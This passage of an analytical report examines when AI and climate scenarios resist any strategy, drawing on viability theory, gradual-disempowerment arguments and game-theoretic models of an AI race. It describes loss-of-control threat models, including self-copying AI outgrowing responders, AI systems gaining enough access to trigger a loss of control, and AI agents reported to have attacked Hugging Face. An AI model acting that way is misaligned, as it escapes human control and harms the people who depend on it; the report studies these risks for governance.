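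The threshold matters more in SSP2, where the IMAGE model could get down to 2.15 watts per square metre. It went no lower partly because its modellers capped the carbon tax at about $1,000 per tonne in 2100. The table counts this near miss as a failure, the same as the others.

In most of the models, "infeasible" meant that the solver found no solution. Rogelj and colleagues left out some ways of removing carbon dioxide, including machines that capture it directly from the air. They also assumed that under SSP3 climate policy stays fragmented until 2050. A single country has to accept that fragmentation, but for the world's governments acting together, the assumption rules out their main strategy until then. The failure to find a solution under SSP3 is therefore weak evidence of what a united world could do with the same population and technology.

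Rogelj and colleagues warn that what is infeasible in a model may be feasible in reality, and vice versa. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's output is only a fact about the model until somebody explains its cause in real-world terms and tries hard to disprove that explanation. Solar power was largely absent from energy models' projections around 2000, but is now central to plans for cutting emissions.

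By this standard the SSP3 result still has some value. A large population, slow gains in efficiency, continued deforestation and late cooperation would all make deep emissions cuts harder, and people can check that reasoning without running a model. The claim that such cuts are "impossible" is weaker because it depends on what the modellers left out.

If a model lacks the mechanism through which a strategy works, the strategy will often have exactly the same outcome as the baseline. A model of AI scenarios with no variable for public opinion, for instance, will show zero gain from a public warning campaign. The analyst should write down each step by which the strategy is supposed to work and check that the model can represent it. The analyst can also run the strategy in a second model with a different structure, although both models may omit the same mechanism.

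### Strategies that work only because someone assumed so

The same climate scenarios illustrate the opposite error. In those that met the target, burning or processing plants for energy and storing the carbon underground removed between 150 and 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century, or about 4 to 30 years of current emissions. The models assume broad public acceptance and few political obstacles. Elder and colleagues say that carbon capture, biofuels and hydrogen feature heavily in modelled pathways, although their use depends on infrastructure, land and public consent, which the models only partly represent.

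A strategy's success may be an artefact if it depends on one input that was chosen rather than calculated. To test this, the analyst can move the doubtful step from the strategy into the scenario. For example, the strategy becomes "try to remove 500 billion tonnes", and the attempt achieves 10%, 50% or all of that in separate scenarios. The results show how much of the planned removal must be achieved for the strategy to succeed.

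A mechanism missing from the model can also cause this error. Burton and colleagues used a model that compares the lifetime costs of power plants, whereas investors in a liberalised market care about expected profit. The researchers acknowledge that renewables are therefore probably less attractive to cautious investors than they are in the model.

### Adding a global halt to the list

Both errors matter in the debate about halting AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares and rates four courses the world could take. Barnett and Scher favour the first, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. The ratings are their own judgements, not based on a model or a survey.

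| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then an internationally coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project to build advanced AI first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

("Lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.)

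Suppose a course fails if it has a high rating for any of the four risks. Every course except the halt then fails, so the future looks persistently bad if the halt is left off the list of courses. Adding the halt to the list changes that result, even though the technology is the same.

This result is less solid than it looks, because a scale with three levels is bound to be sensitive to single ratings and to the standard for passing. The threat of sabotage fails only because its risk of war is rated "High". A critic who thinks that deterrence would keep the peace could change that rating to "Mid", and the threat of sabotage would then pass too, without any halt. A stricter critic who required a low rating for every risk would fail the halt as well, because of its risk of lock-in.

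The larger problem is that the ratings apply to a halt already in place. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, and wrote in May 2025 that there was not enough political will for one. They therefore mainly ask for an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide if governments later decide to.

Whether the halt belongs on the list depends on the scenario and the actor. In a future where the major powers would agree to a halt and could verify it, a coalition of governments can choose it, so the future isn't hopeless on these ratings. Where one major power refuses, the others can only try to persuade it or choose among the remaining strategies. A single government can only try to negotiate a global halt, so a study should rate that attempt, including what happens if it fails.

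Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% with a halt in place, 50% under the best alternative, and 60% after a failed attempt that wasted valuable time. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the overall risk is

10p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 50p percent.

Trying for a halt beats the alternative if p, the chance that the attempt succeeds, is above 20%. But if any risk over 30% counts as bad, the future stays persistently bad unless p is at least 60%. At p = 40%, trying for a halt is the best available strategy and the risk is still 40%. People who argue about whether a halt is "realistic" could make progress by estimating p and how bad a failed attempt would be separately.

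### A checklist for readers

Someone judging a study that claims nothing helps can ask:

1. Did the last few strategies that the analysts added still raise the best outcome?
2. Did they test all the measures together, and plans that react to events?
3. How many scenarios remain bad if the threshold moves a little?
4. Are there many exact ties or gains of zero?
5. Would raters with a different outlook agree, and can they say where each strategy fails?
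6. Did anyone optimise for the bad scenario alone, or show that even the most extreme action falls short?
7. Can the model represent every step by which the strategies would work?
8. Where a strategy does succeed, did the analysts rate the attempt or assume that it works?

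## Why speed, irreversibility and missing parts make a scenario resistant

If a scenario still looks resistant after all these checks, something in the scenario itself should explain why. The problem may grow too fast, people may notice it too late, the response may need too many things to go right at once, or the change may be impossible to undo. In each case there can be a point after which no policy works, and that point often comes before anything has visibly gone wrong. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics dating from 1976, can describe it precisely.

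### The viability kernel

In viability theory, a system's state changes over time, somebody can influence the change to a limited extent, and certain limits must hold at every moment. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, compare two starting points that are both within the limits. From one of them, every possible path eventually breaks the limits. From the other, at least one path respects them. The viability kernel is the set of all states that still have such a path. If K is the set of acceptable states and x(t) is the state at time t, the kernel is

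Viab(K) = {x(0) in K : under at least one policy, x(t) stays in K for all t ≥ 0}.

Outside the kernel, no policy keeps the system within the limits.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can take 8 metres per second off its speed every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. At 24 metres from the wall, the car is undamaged and so still within the limits, but it is already outside the kernel.

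Braking still helps a lot, because the car will hit the wall at 4 metres per second instead of 20. If any collision counts as bad, this scenario is persistently bad but not resistant. If the driver starts braking only 2 metres from the wall, the car hits it at about 19 metres per second, and the scenario is also resistant. So the kernel identifies the states in which every policy fails, but the analyst still has to calculate the gain from strategy.

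*A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) describes two remedies when a system reaches the edge of its limits and is heading past them. One is to find a new control that turns the system back, such as steering a car around a wall. The other is to widen the limits, for instance by accepting a dented bumper. In this report's terms, the first adds a strategy and the second lowers the threshold.

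Computing a kernel requires equations for how the system changes over time. Engineers have these for aircraft, and Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre's book includes a calculation of a safe flight envelope. Nobody has them for a society adopting AI, so for now we can use the kernel to organise arguments about AI but not to calculate a real deadline.

### Which bad states allow recovery

A system that breaks its limits may still be able to return within them. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) sorts states by whether they allow a return, and by how much effort it then takes to stay within the limits. In the paper's analogy, humanity is in a small boat on a river where only the sunny parts are acceptable. The boat drifts unless people row, and in the rapids rowing is useless.

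| Region | Acceptable now? | What rowing can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Yes | Nobody needs to row, because the boat stays in the sun by itself |
| Glade | Yes | The boat can reach a shelter without leaving the sun |
| Lake | Yes | The boat can stay in the sun if people row forever, or reach a shelter by passing through the dark |
| Backwater | Yes | The boat can stay in the sun if people row forever, but cannot reach a shelter |
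| Rest of the upstream and downstream | Yes or no | A period in the dark is unavoidable, but the boat can then return to the sun for good |
| Eddy | Yes or no | The boat can return to the sun again and again, but never stay |
| Abyss | Yes or no | The boat will end up in a trench whatever anyone does |
| Trench | No | The boat can never return to the sun |

The shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters make up the kernel. Which of the other regions count as persistently bad depends on the outcome measure. All of them count if one bad year is a failure, but only the eddies, abysses and trenches count if the measure is the long run. An abyss is the easiest of these to miss because conditions there can be acceptable for a long time.

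Suppose a country discovers that its electricity grid depends on AI systems it cannot fully trust. It can remove them, endure weeks of blackouts and be safe afterwards, or it can keep the power on and monitor the systems forever. A situation that poses this choice is a lake, and Heitzig and colleagues call the choice the lake dilemma. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes lakes where people can postpone the choice indefinitely from "time-limited lakes", which have a fixed deadline. For the grid, the deadline might be the day the last engineers who can run it by hand retire. After that, the country is in a backwater, where it can only go on monitoring.

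These regions don't measure the gain either. Even in a trench, good management could make the difference between hardship and famine.

### Problems that grow faster than the response

In an invented example, a problem doubles in size every day, and responders can contain it up to 1,000 times its starting size. After t days it is 2ᵗ times its starting size, so they have log₂ 1,000 days, or about ten. With ten times the capacity, they would have log₂ 10,000 days, or about 13.3, which is only 3.3 days more.

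If the problem doubles every D days and responders can contain C times its starting size, the deadline is D × log₂ C. Slowing the problem down therefore helps much more than adding capacity. If it doubles every two days instead of every day, the deadline moves from ten days to twenty. To get twenty days through capacity alone, responders would need to contain about a million times the starting size instead of about a thousand.

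Responding becomes almost pointless soon after the deadline passes. On day 11 the problem is 2,048 times its starting size, and if the responders remove 1,000 units in one effort, the problem takes nearly a day to return to that size. On day 14 it is 16,384 times its starting size, and it recovers from the same effort in only about two hours. The scenario is persistently bad from the tenth day and becomes resistant within a week after that.

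The result depends heavily on the problem continuing to double. A self-copying AI that runs out of money or machines at 500 times its starting size never reaches the responders' limit. The responders' capacity may grow too, for example if they use AI to find the copies. If their capacity doubles every two days, they have about twenty days, and if it doubles every day, the problem never outgrows them. Anyone who claims that a scenario is too fast to handle should therefore estimate both growth rates and when the problem would stop growing.

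New laws take far too long to pass during a ten-day crisis like this one, so a power that requires a new law is available only if legislators passed the law beforehand. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which publishes scenarios about AI and society, notes in *The closing window for AI governance* that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass. CFG also cites estimates that more computing power and better algorithms together increase the effective capability of AI systems 12 to 15 times a year. At that rate, it would increase about 1,700 to 3,400 times over three years. These figures measure what goes into AI systems, and the harm the systems could do may grow much more slowly.

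### Problems that people notice late

Noticing a problem uses up part of the same ten days. A driver who takes one second to see the wall covers 20 metres before braking, so the car needs 45 metres to stop instead of 25.

Two incidents in 2026 illustrate the delays. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. The Australian government learned on 10 September that a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, had been breached 84 days earlier, on 18 June.

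The two delays measure different things. Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, while the Australian date is when the government found out, so somebody else may have known sooner. A response can need all of this information, because the victim may be unable to switch off the attacker, and the organisation that is able to may not know that it needs to act. The parties involved contained both incidents, so the dates are evidence of delay but don't show that no response could have worked.

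In the invented example, a nine-day delay would let the problem grow to 512 times its starting size and leave the responders only about one day to agree on a plan and carry it out. If they noticed the problem after one day instead, they would gain eight days. They would need 256 times as much capacity to gain the same amount of time. Earlier detection would probably bring more false alarms, though.

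### Responses that need every part to work

Some responses fail if any part fails. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated. If a response needs 12 capabilities, each works 90% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all 12 work is 0.9¹², or 28%. A government that spends its whole budget on perfecting one of them raises this only to 0.9¹¹, or 31%. For the response to work 90% of the time, each capability would have to work about 99.1% of the time.

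A capability that doesn't exist has a reliability of zero, and so does any response that needs it. If only one is missing, building it raises the chance of success from 0 to 28%, far more than perfecting any of the other eleven would. If two are missing, building either one alone leaves the chance at zero.

A 28% chance of avoiding a disaster that would otherwise be certain is a large gain. Needing twelve fairly reliable parts can therefore make a scenario persistently bad without making it resistant. For the gain to be tiny, a part must be missing or most of them must be unreliable. If each of the twelve works half the time, they all work together about once in 4,000 attempts. The calculation also assumes that a response does no good unless every part works, but a real response with eleven working parts might still do some.

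Failures in a real crisis are unlikely to be independent. A single power cut could disable the monitoring system, the emergency phone lines and the computers that issue legal orders. If each capability still works 90% of the time overall, the response works more often when capabilities fail together than when they fail independently. If all twelve always fail together, the response works 90% of the time. If a shared failure disables everything 5% of the time, and each capability is independently about 94.7% reliable the rest of the time, the response works about 50% of the time.

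The chance can also be lower than 28%. If the twelve teams compete for the same few specialists, one team may succeed only because another has too few. With enough competition, at least one team could fail every time, and the response would never work.

Backups help less when they fail together. If either of two methods is enough and each works 90% of the time, at least one works 99% of the time when they fail independently, but only 90% of the time when they always fail together. The chance of success is also lower if analysts measured the 90% in ordinary conditions and a crisis adds a shared failure. A 50% chance of such a failure would cut the 28% to 14%.

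The best investment also changes when all twelve capabilities fail for one shared reason. Removing that cause fixes all of them, while perfecting a single capability does nothing.

A fast crisis makes missing and unreliable parts more serious, because it leaves no time to try again. If responders had time for five independent attempts, each with a 28% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 81% of the time. That figure is optimistic, because whatever made the first attempt fail would often make the second fail too.

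### Changes that remove the way back

Extra time does not help if the means of reversing a change are disappearing. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to lead companies and governments to give AI systems broader permissions in high-stakes areas such as defence. Unless people manage this carefully, society could enter what the paper calls a "state of vulnerability". AI systems would then have, or be able to get on their own, enough access, resources and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggered it, such as misalignment or a malfunction.

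Society can enter this state without anything bad happening. If people can still take the permissions back, the state may be a glade, or a lake if doing so would be painfully disruptive. If they can't, it is at best a backwater. Stix and colleagues doubt that anyone can rule out both kinds of catalyst, since malfunctions could occur even if researchers solved misalignment. They therefore recommend holding the vulnerability in "perennial suspension", with testing, monitoring, limits on what AI systems can do, and emergency plans.

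"Perennial" is a demanding standard. If these safeguards have a 2% chance of failing each year, the chance that they last fifty years is about 36%. Stix and colleagues conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely, though they estimate no probabilities. Their conclusion depends on how quickly people improve the safeguards. If the annual chance of failure started at 2% and halved every ten years, the chance that the safeguards never fail would be about two-thirds.

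Stix and colleagues leave out the gradual loss of human influence because it is so uncertain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loss could become permanent without any sudden jump in AI capability or any AI system trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because economies and states cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse an order.

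If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't, and governments will face similar pressure from their rivals. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens.

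Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion. That could weaken corrections by other institutions, such as a government plan to tax AI profits and share them out. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to go back later.

Each step makes the outcome worse and also takes away a strategy. Strikes have little force when machines can do the strikers' work, as do tax boycotts when most revenue comes from AI companies. So as the best attainable outcome gets worse, strategy also helps less. Power becomes most entrenched when automated police and soldiers can stop a protest before it spreads, because that rules out revolt, the last strategy left.

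In the milder version of this future, people could be richer than they are now while they lose influence over what the economy produces and what governments do. They could still be prosperous when it was already too late to stop that loss of influence from making them destitute.

A scenario may also have no obvious moment to raise the alarm. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a gradual loss of control doesn't come from a single AI system causing a single defining event. The paper concludes that much of the work of reducing this risk has to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's basic needs are met. It also allows that a critical event may finally trigger the catastrophe, but by then earlier disruptions have weakened society's ability to recover.

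This is a problem for plans that wait for a trigger. Officials could follow a rule like "Cut off the machines when there are more than 100 copies" by counting copies, but influence over a society is much harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues call for attempts to estimate the degree of disempowerment. One rough indicator might be labour's share of GDP, which has been stable for over a century in the United States. A government could commit to act if that share fell below, say, 50%, although people's influence over politics and culture could decline without the share changing.

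### Whether slow change is easier to stop

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that slow change leaves people time to notice and resist. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, and that they treat people largely as onlookers. In his view, people act on what they expect AI to do, so serious conflict could begin well before AI can replace them. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

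Jedlička can point to many past examples of resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike to demand rules on AI, and some protesters have gone on hunger strike against frontier AI development. He expects the resistance to grow, partly because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than the weavers were.

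He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The EU has strong labour protections and strict AI rules, China's Communist Party keeps tight control over the technology, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. If people were disempowered in only some of these societies, the others could learn from the mistake.

This weakens the claim that disempowerment would happen smoothly or everywhere at once, but it is less convincing as evidence that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself says that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact, and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Differences between countries also help less if the countries that protect their people fall behind those that don't.

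A slow pace helps less if people lose their bargaining power before they use it. Suppose citizens' bargaining power falls by 5% a year, and a successful reform needs at least 60% of what they have today. They have about ten years to act, but no event marks the deadline. That is enough time to pass three laws as slow as the AI Act, one after another. But if they don't agree that there is a problem until half of their bargaining power is gone, they will be more than three years too late.

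The other common reply is that entrenched systems have fallen before, including some that seemed permanent. Kulveit and colleagues agree, but say those systems fell because they still relied on people. Abusive regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs, and soldiers could refuse to fire. If AI replaced the soldiers, officials and workers, we could learn little from past collapses about whether the new system could fall.

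That answer works only once the replacement is nearly complete. An automated state would still need electricity, spare parts and chips, and as long as people produce, transport or repair any of these, they keep some leverage. Systems can also remain locked in for decades and then change quickly. Jedlička gives the example of American railways, which used more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War. The Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. But that change took a war, and railway track can't resist being replaced, as an automated state might.

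Resistance could be effective while a state still depends on its people and almost useless afterwards, so Jedlička could be right about one date and Kulveit and colleagues about another. An analyst who includes such a future in the table should record how much the state still depends on its citizens' taxes, work and military service on the date each strategy begins.

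## Why rivalry makes a scenario resistant

Some scenarios are hard to improve even though a good result is technically possible. For example, two governments might both be able to slow AI development and be safer if both did, but each could lose by slowing down alone.

### Failing alone and failing together

A rival's behaviour is part of the scenario for one government acting alone, but part of the strategy for two governments acting together. Let u(a, b, x) be the outcome in scenario x when the first government does a and the second does b. If the rival does b, the future is persistently bad for the first government alone when

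max u(a, b, x) < T, over every a it could choose.

It is persistently bad for the two together when

max u(a, b, x) < T, over every a and b they could choose.

The second claim is much stronger, because it means even a binding agreement would fail. Most models of an AI race support only the first claim. Their premise is that joint restraint would work, and their results concern whether self-interested rivals would choose it.

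The answer to that question depends on whether the outcome is stable, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone (a Nash equilibrium). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. People often describe the AI race this way, arguing that if we don't build it, somebody worse will. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that description. So does *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which calls the race a trust dilemma, in which restraint is the better choice for a state that can count on its rival to do the same.

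### A model of two states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when each description is right. Their preprint is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant domains. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

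Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means the loser gets nothing. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

A state that "pauses" can still win, so pausing here is more like developing with every possible precaution. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. With σ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 4.5, so a state that is level with its rival goes from a 50% to an 82% chance of winning.

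The table gives the payoffs to one state when the two are level, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. (The figures come from putting these values into the paper's formula.)

| Choices | Payoff | If C = 1 | If C = 2 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.69 − 0.12C | 0.57 | 0.45 | 12% |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.18 − 0.12C | 0.06 | −0.06 | 12% |
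| Both race | 0.43 − 0.15C | 0.28 | 0.13 | 15% |

In the column for C = 1, a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. If its rival pauses, a state gets 0.57 by racing and 0.50 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 0.28 by racing and 0.06 by pausing. Each state therefore races whatever it expects its rival to do, and each ends up with 0.28, when it could have had 0.50 if both had paused.

Suppose an analyst counts any chance of catastrophe above 5% as bad. The two states together can lower the chance to zero, but while the rival races, one state alone can at best lower it from 15% to 12%. For that state, the scenario is therefore persistently bad and close to resistant.

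In this model, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race at any lead and any C, because a pause carries no risk and someone still wins in the end. The model therefore cannot produce a joint failure. But if developing with every precaution still carried a 10% risk, even a perfectly kept agreement would miss the 5% threshold.

### When racing is the only stable outcome

Roussel and colleagues find four "strategic worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In Preemption, a mutual race is the only stable outcome.

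The condition for Preemption follows from the payoffs. When the states are level, racing against a pausing rival pays more than joining the pause if

0.69 − 0.12C > 0.50,

which, before rounding, means C below 1.59. Racing in reply to a racing rival pays more for any C below 8.86. Both conditions hold if C is below 1.59, so Preemption ends there. Between 1.59 and 8.86 the states are in Trust, and above 8.86 they are in Safe Harmony.

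When one state is ahead, let P be the frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Preemption then requires that the laggard would race even against a pausing frontrunner, and that the frontrunner would race in reply. With the 15% risk and σ = 0.1, the paper's thresholds become

C < 5.18WP − 1 and C < 19.73W(1 − P) − 1.

The next table starts from the case with C = 1 and changes one thing at a time.

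| Change | Preemption ends when | The states move to |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe looks worse | C is above 1.59 | Trust |
| Winning matters less | W is below 0.77 | Trust |
| Racing looks more dangerous | the risk is above about 22% | Trust |
| The technology is more uncertain | σ is above 0.16 | Trust |
| One state is further ahead | P is above 90% | Subversion |

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, Preemption is strongest when the frontrunner has about a 79% chance of winning, although they describe it as strongest when the states are nearly level. With C = 2, the states are in Trust when level and in Preemption when P is between 58% and 85%. A laggard that pauses will probably lose, so its main hope is to race. A government that widens its lead to make its country safer could therefore destroy a stable pause first.

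The paper bases its 15% figure on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Those surveys don't measure the model's input, which is how much risk racing adds compared with pausing.

The same 15% determines how much speed a state gains by racing, so the model leaves out a government that thinks racing is both fast and nearly safe. If racing still multiplied the odds by 4.5 but carried only a 1% risk, Preemption between level states would last until C reached about 38. Two governments that agree on how terrible a catastrophe would be could still race because they think one is unlikely.

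Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because the perceived harm of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This is good evidence of growing concern, but C is measured relative to the value of winning, so it may not have risen if governments have also come to value winning more.

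### Where the models disagree

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, use a similar game with a gloomier result. Two countries choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. Accelerating is then the better choice whatever the rival does if

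(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20 and x is 20%. The left side is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 24. If that cost is 1,000, they can hold back together and neither will want to accelerate alone. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still gains 24 by accelerating too, because the 1,000 is lost either way. A mutual race is therefore stable in this game, however bad the catastrophe is.

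The difference comes from one assumption about what a careful side achieves when its rival is careless. In the RAND game, its care does nothing for safety. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the careful side might still win and so avoid a catastrophe, which means a high enough C makes pausing worthwhile even against a racing rival.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), restraint by one side also has some value, but the game unfolds over time. Two firms can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, and a firm that matches this speed is "pacing". Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, there is a constant danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

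If the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety research, the result depends on two cut-offs. The firms race if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth each loses when both pace. Only pacing is possible if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, the larger loss to a firm that slows down against a rival that always races. Between the cut-offs, the firms may either race or pace. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms then lose less by waiting for it.

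| Model | Effect of one side's restraint while the other races | Result when the danger is very high |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | None, because both still pay the full shared cost | A mutual race and mutual restraint are both stable |
| Roussel and colleagues | No catastrophe if the careful side wins | Both pause |
| Fudenberg and Koh | No danger while the leader keeps level with safety | Both pace |

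Which assumption is better depends on what happens after someone wins. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race then stops, though they acknowledge that the loser might carry on and build its own system. If it does, and the winner can't prevent or contain a carelessly built one, the RAND assumption is closer to the truth.

Below the lower cut-off in Fudenberg and Koh's game, both firms prefer racing, so they don't need an agreement. They count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. A public that cares about that harm could see the same future as terrible, and better communication between the firms wouldn't improve it. A government would have to change what the firms stand to gain or lose.

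*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a second RAND paper, models a rivalry in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation gives the highest growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant result, and the prospect of an AI "wonder weapon" or a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment.

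### Verification, payments and repeated play

Verification helps most in the Trust world. In the two-state model with C = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will. Inspectors who can confirm a pause could give it that confidence. If C rises to 5, the state needs to be only about 20% sure, so weaker inspections would be enough.

In a prisoner's dilemma, verification alone achieves little, because a state that knows its rival has paused still gains by racing. It must also stand to lose something if it races. Payments between the rivals are one possibility, though the race models here barely cover them. In the two-state case with C = 1, the mutual pause becomes stable if both states promise that the winner will give the loser at least about 14% of the prize. But the loser would have to collect from a state that had just acquired superintelligence. Payments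 made before either state wins, or deposits that a state forfeits if inspectors catch it racing, would be easier to enforce.

Countries can also punish cheating if the game is repeated. Abraham and colleagues extend their game to many rounds, any of which may end with the arrival of AGI. Under a "grim trigger", both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. With the earlier numbers and a shared cost of 10, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that in each round before AGI, mutual restraint earns each country 2 more than mutual acceleration, and a lone accelerator earns 4 more. By their formula, the agreement holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 43%. The threat of punishment deters less as AGI seems closer, because the game is more likely to end before the punishment takes effect.

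More rounds can also make matters worse. In Root's model, they strengthen the incentives to compete. Extra rounds help rivals if they use them to watch each other and respond, but also give them more chances to attack.

A punishment must also come soon enough to deter cheating. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when firms can hide a new model until they deploy it. A firm that secretly races for a time L gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. With their illustrative profit values, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.6 a year, their formula gives about one month as the longest delay at which punishment still deters cheating. With a hazard of 0.9, the limit is about seven months, because cheating is then more dangerous for the cheat as well. These hazards are far too high to be forecasts. Outside evaluators who see models before deployment would shorten the actual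 delay.

### What people did in 43 games

Real players have more options than a two-choice model allows. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, representing the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn they choose policies and allocate research effort, openly or in secret. The most advanced AI in the game is "radically transformative", on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

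Several patterns recurred:

- When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it themselves.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and defections were common in those that did.
- In quite a few games, the side that was falling behind attacked the leader to stop it.
- Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, and if any of their systems was unsafe, the story ended badly.
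- No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game.

The simultaneous finishes support the RAND assumption that one careful team can't protect everyone. The attacks fit an argument by Katzke and Futerman: if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, a race for it also raises the risk of war between great powers. In the two-state model, that would mean that when W is large, C tends to be large too.

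The games also include something close to a joint failure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the best chances came from early recognition of the problem, trust built over years, and treaties with rigorous verification. Even then, the facilitator typically rolled dice to decide whether the AI was safe. An agreement gave safety research more time but could not guarantee its success.

This is weak evidence about how governments would behave. Three facilitators who helped design the game and judged the players' moves also wrote the paper about what usually happened. They completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they mostly describe frequencies with phrases such as "quite a few". Most groups found the game by word of mouth, and at least 39 games included people who worked in AI or were training to.

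The rules also encourage some of the patterns. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator might secretly ask each one whether it wanted to cheat, which makes the option hard to overlook. The game also has a last turn, and in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, rational players defect from the start because nobody can punish them after the final round. Real governments don't know when their last turn will be, so they may have more reason to keep an agreement. The games are better at showing how an agreement might break than how often one would.

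### What companies and governments have agreed to

Pacing became a practical question in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits.

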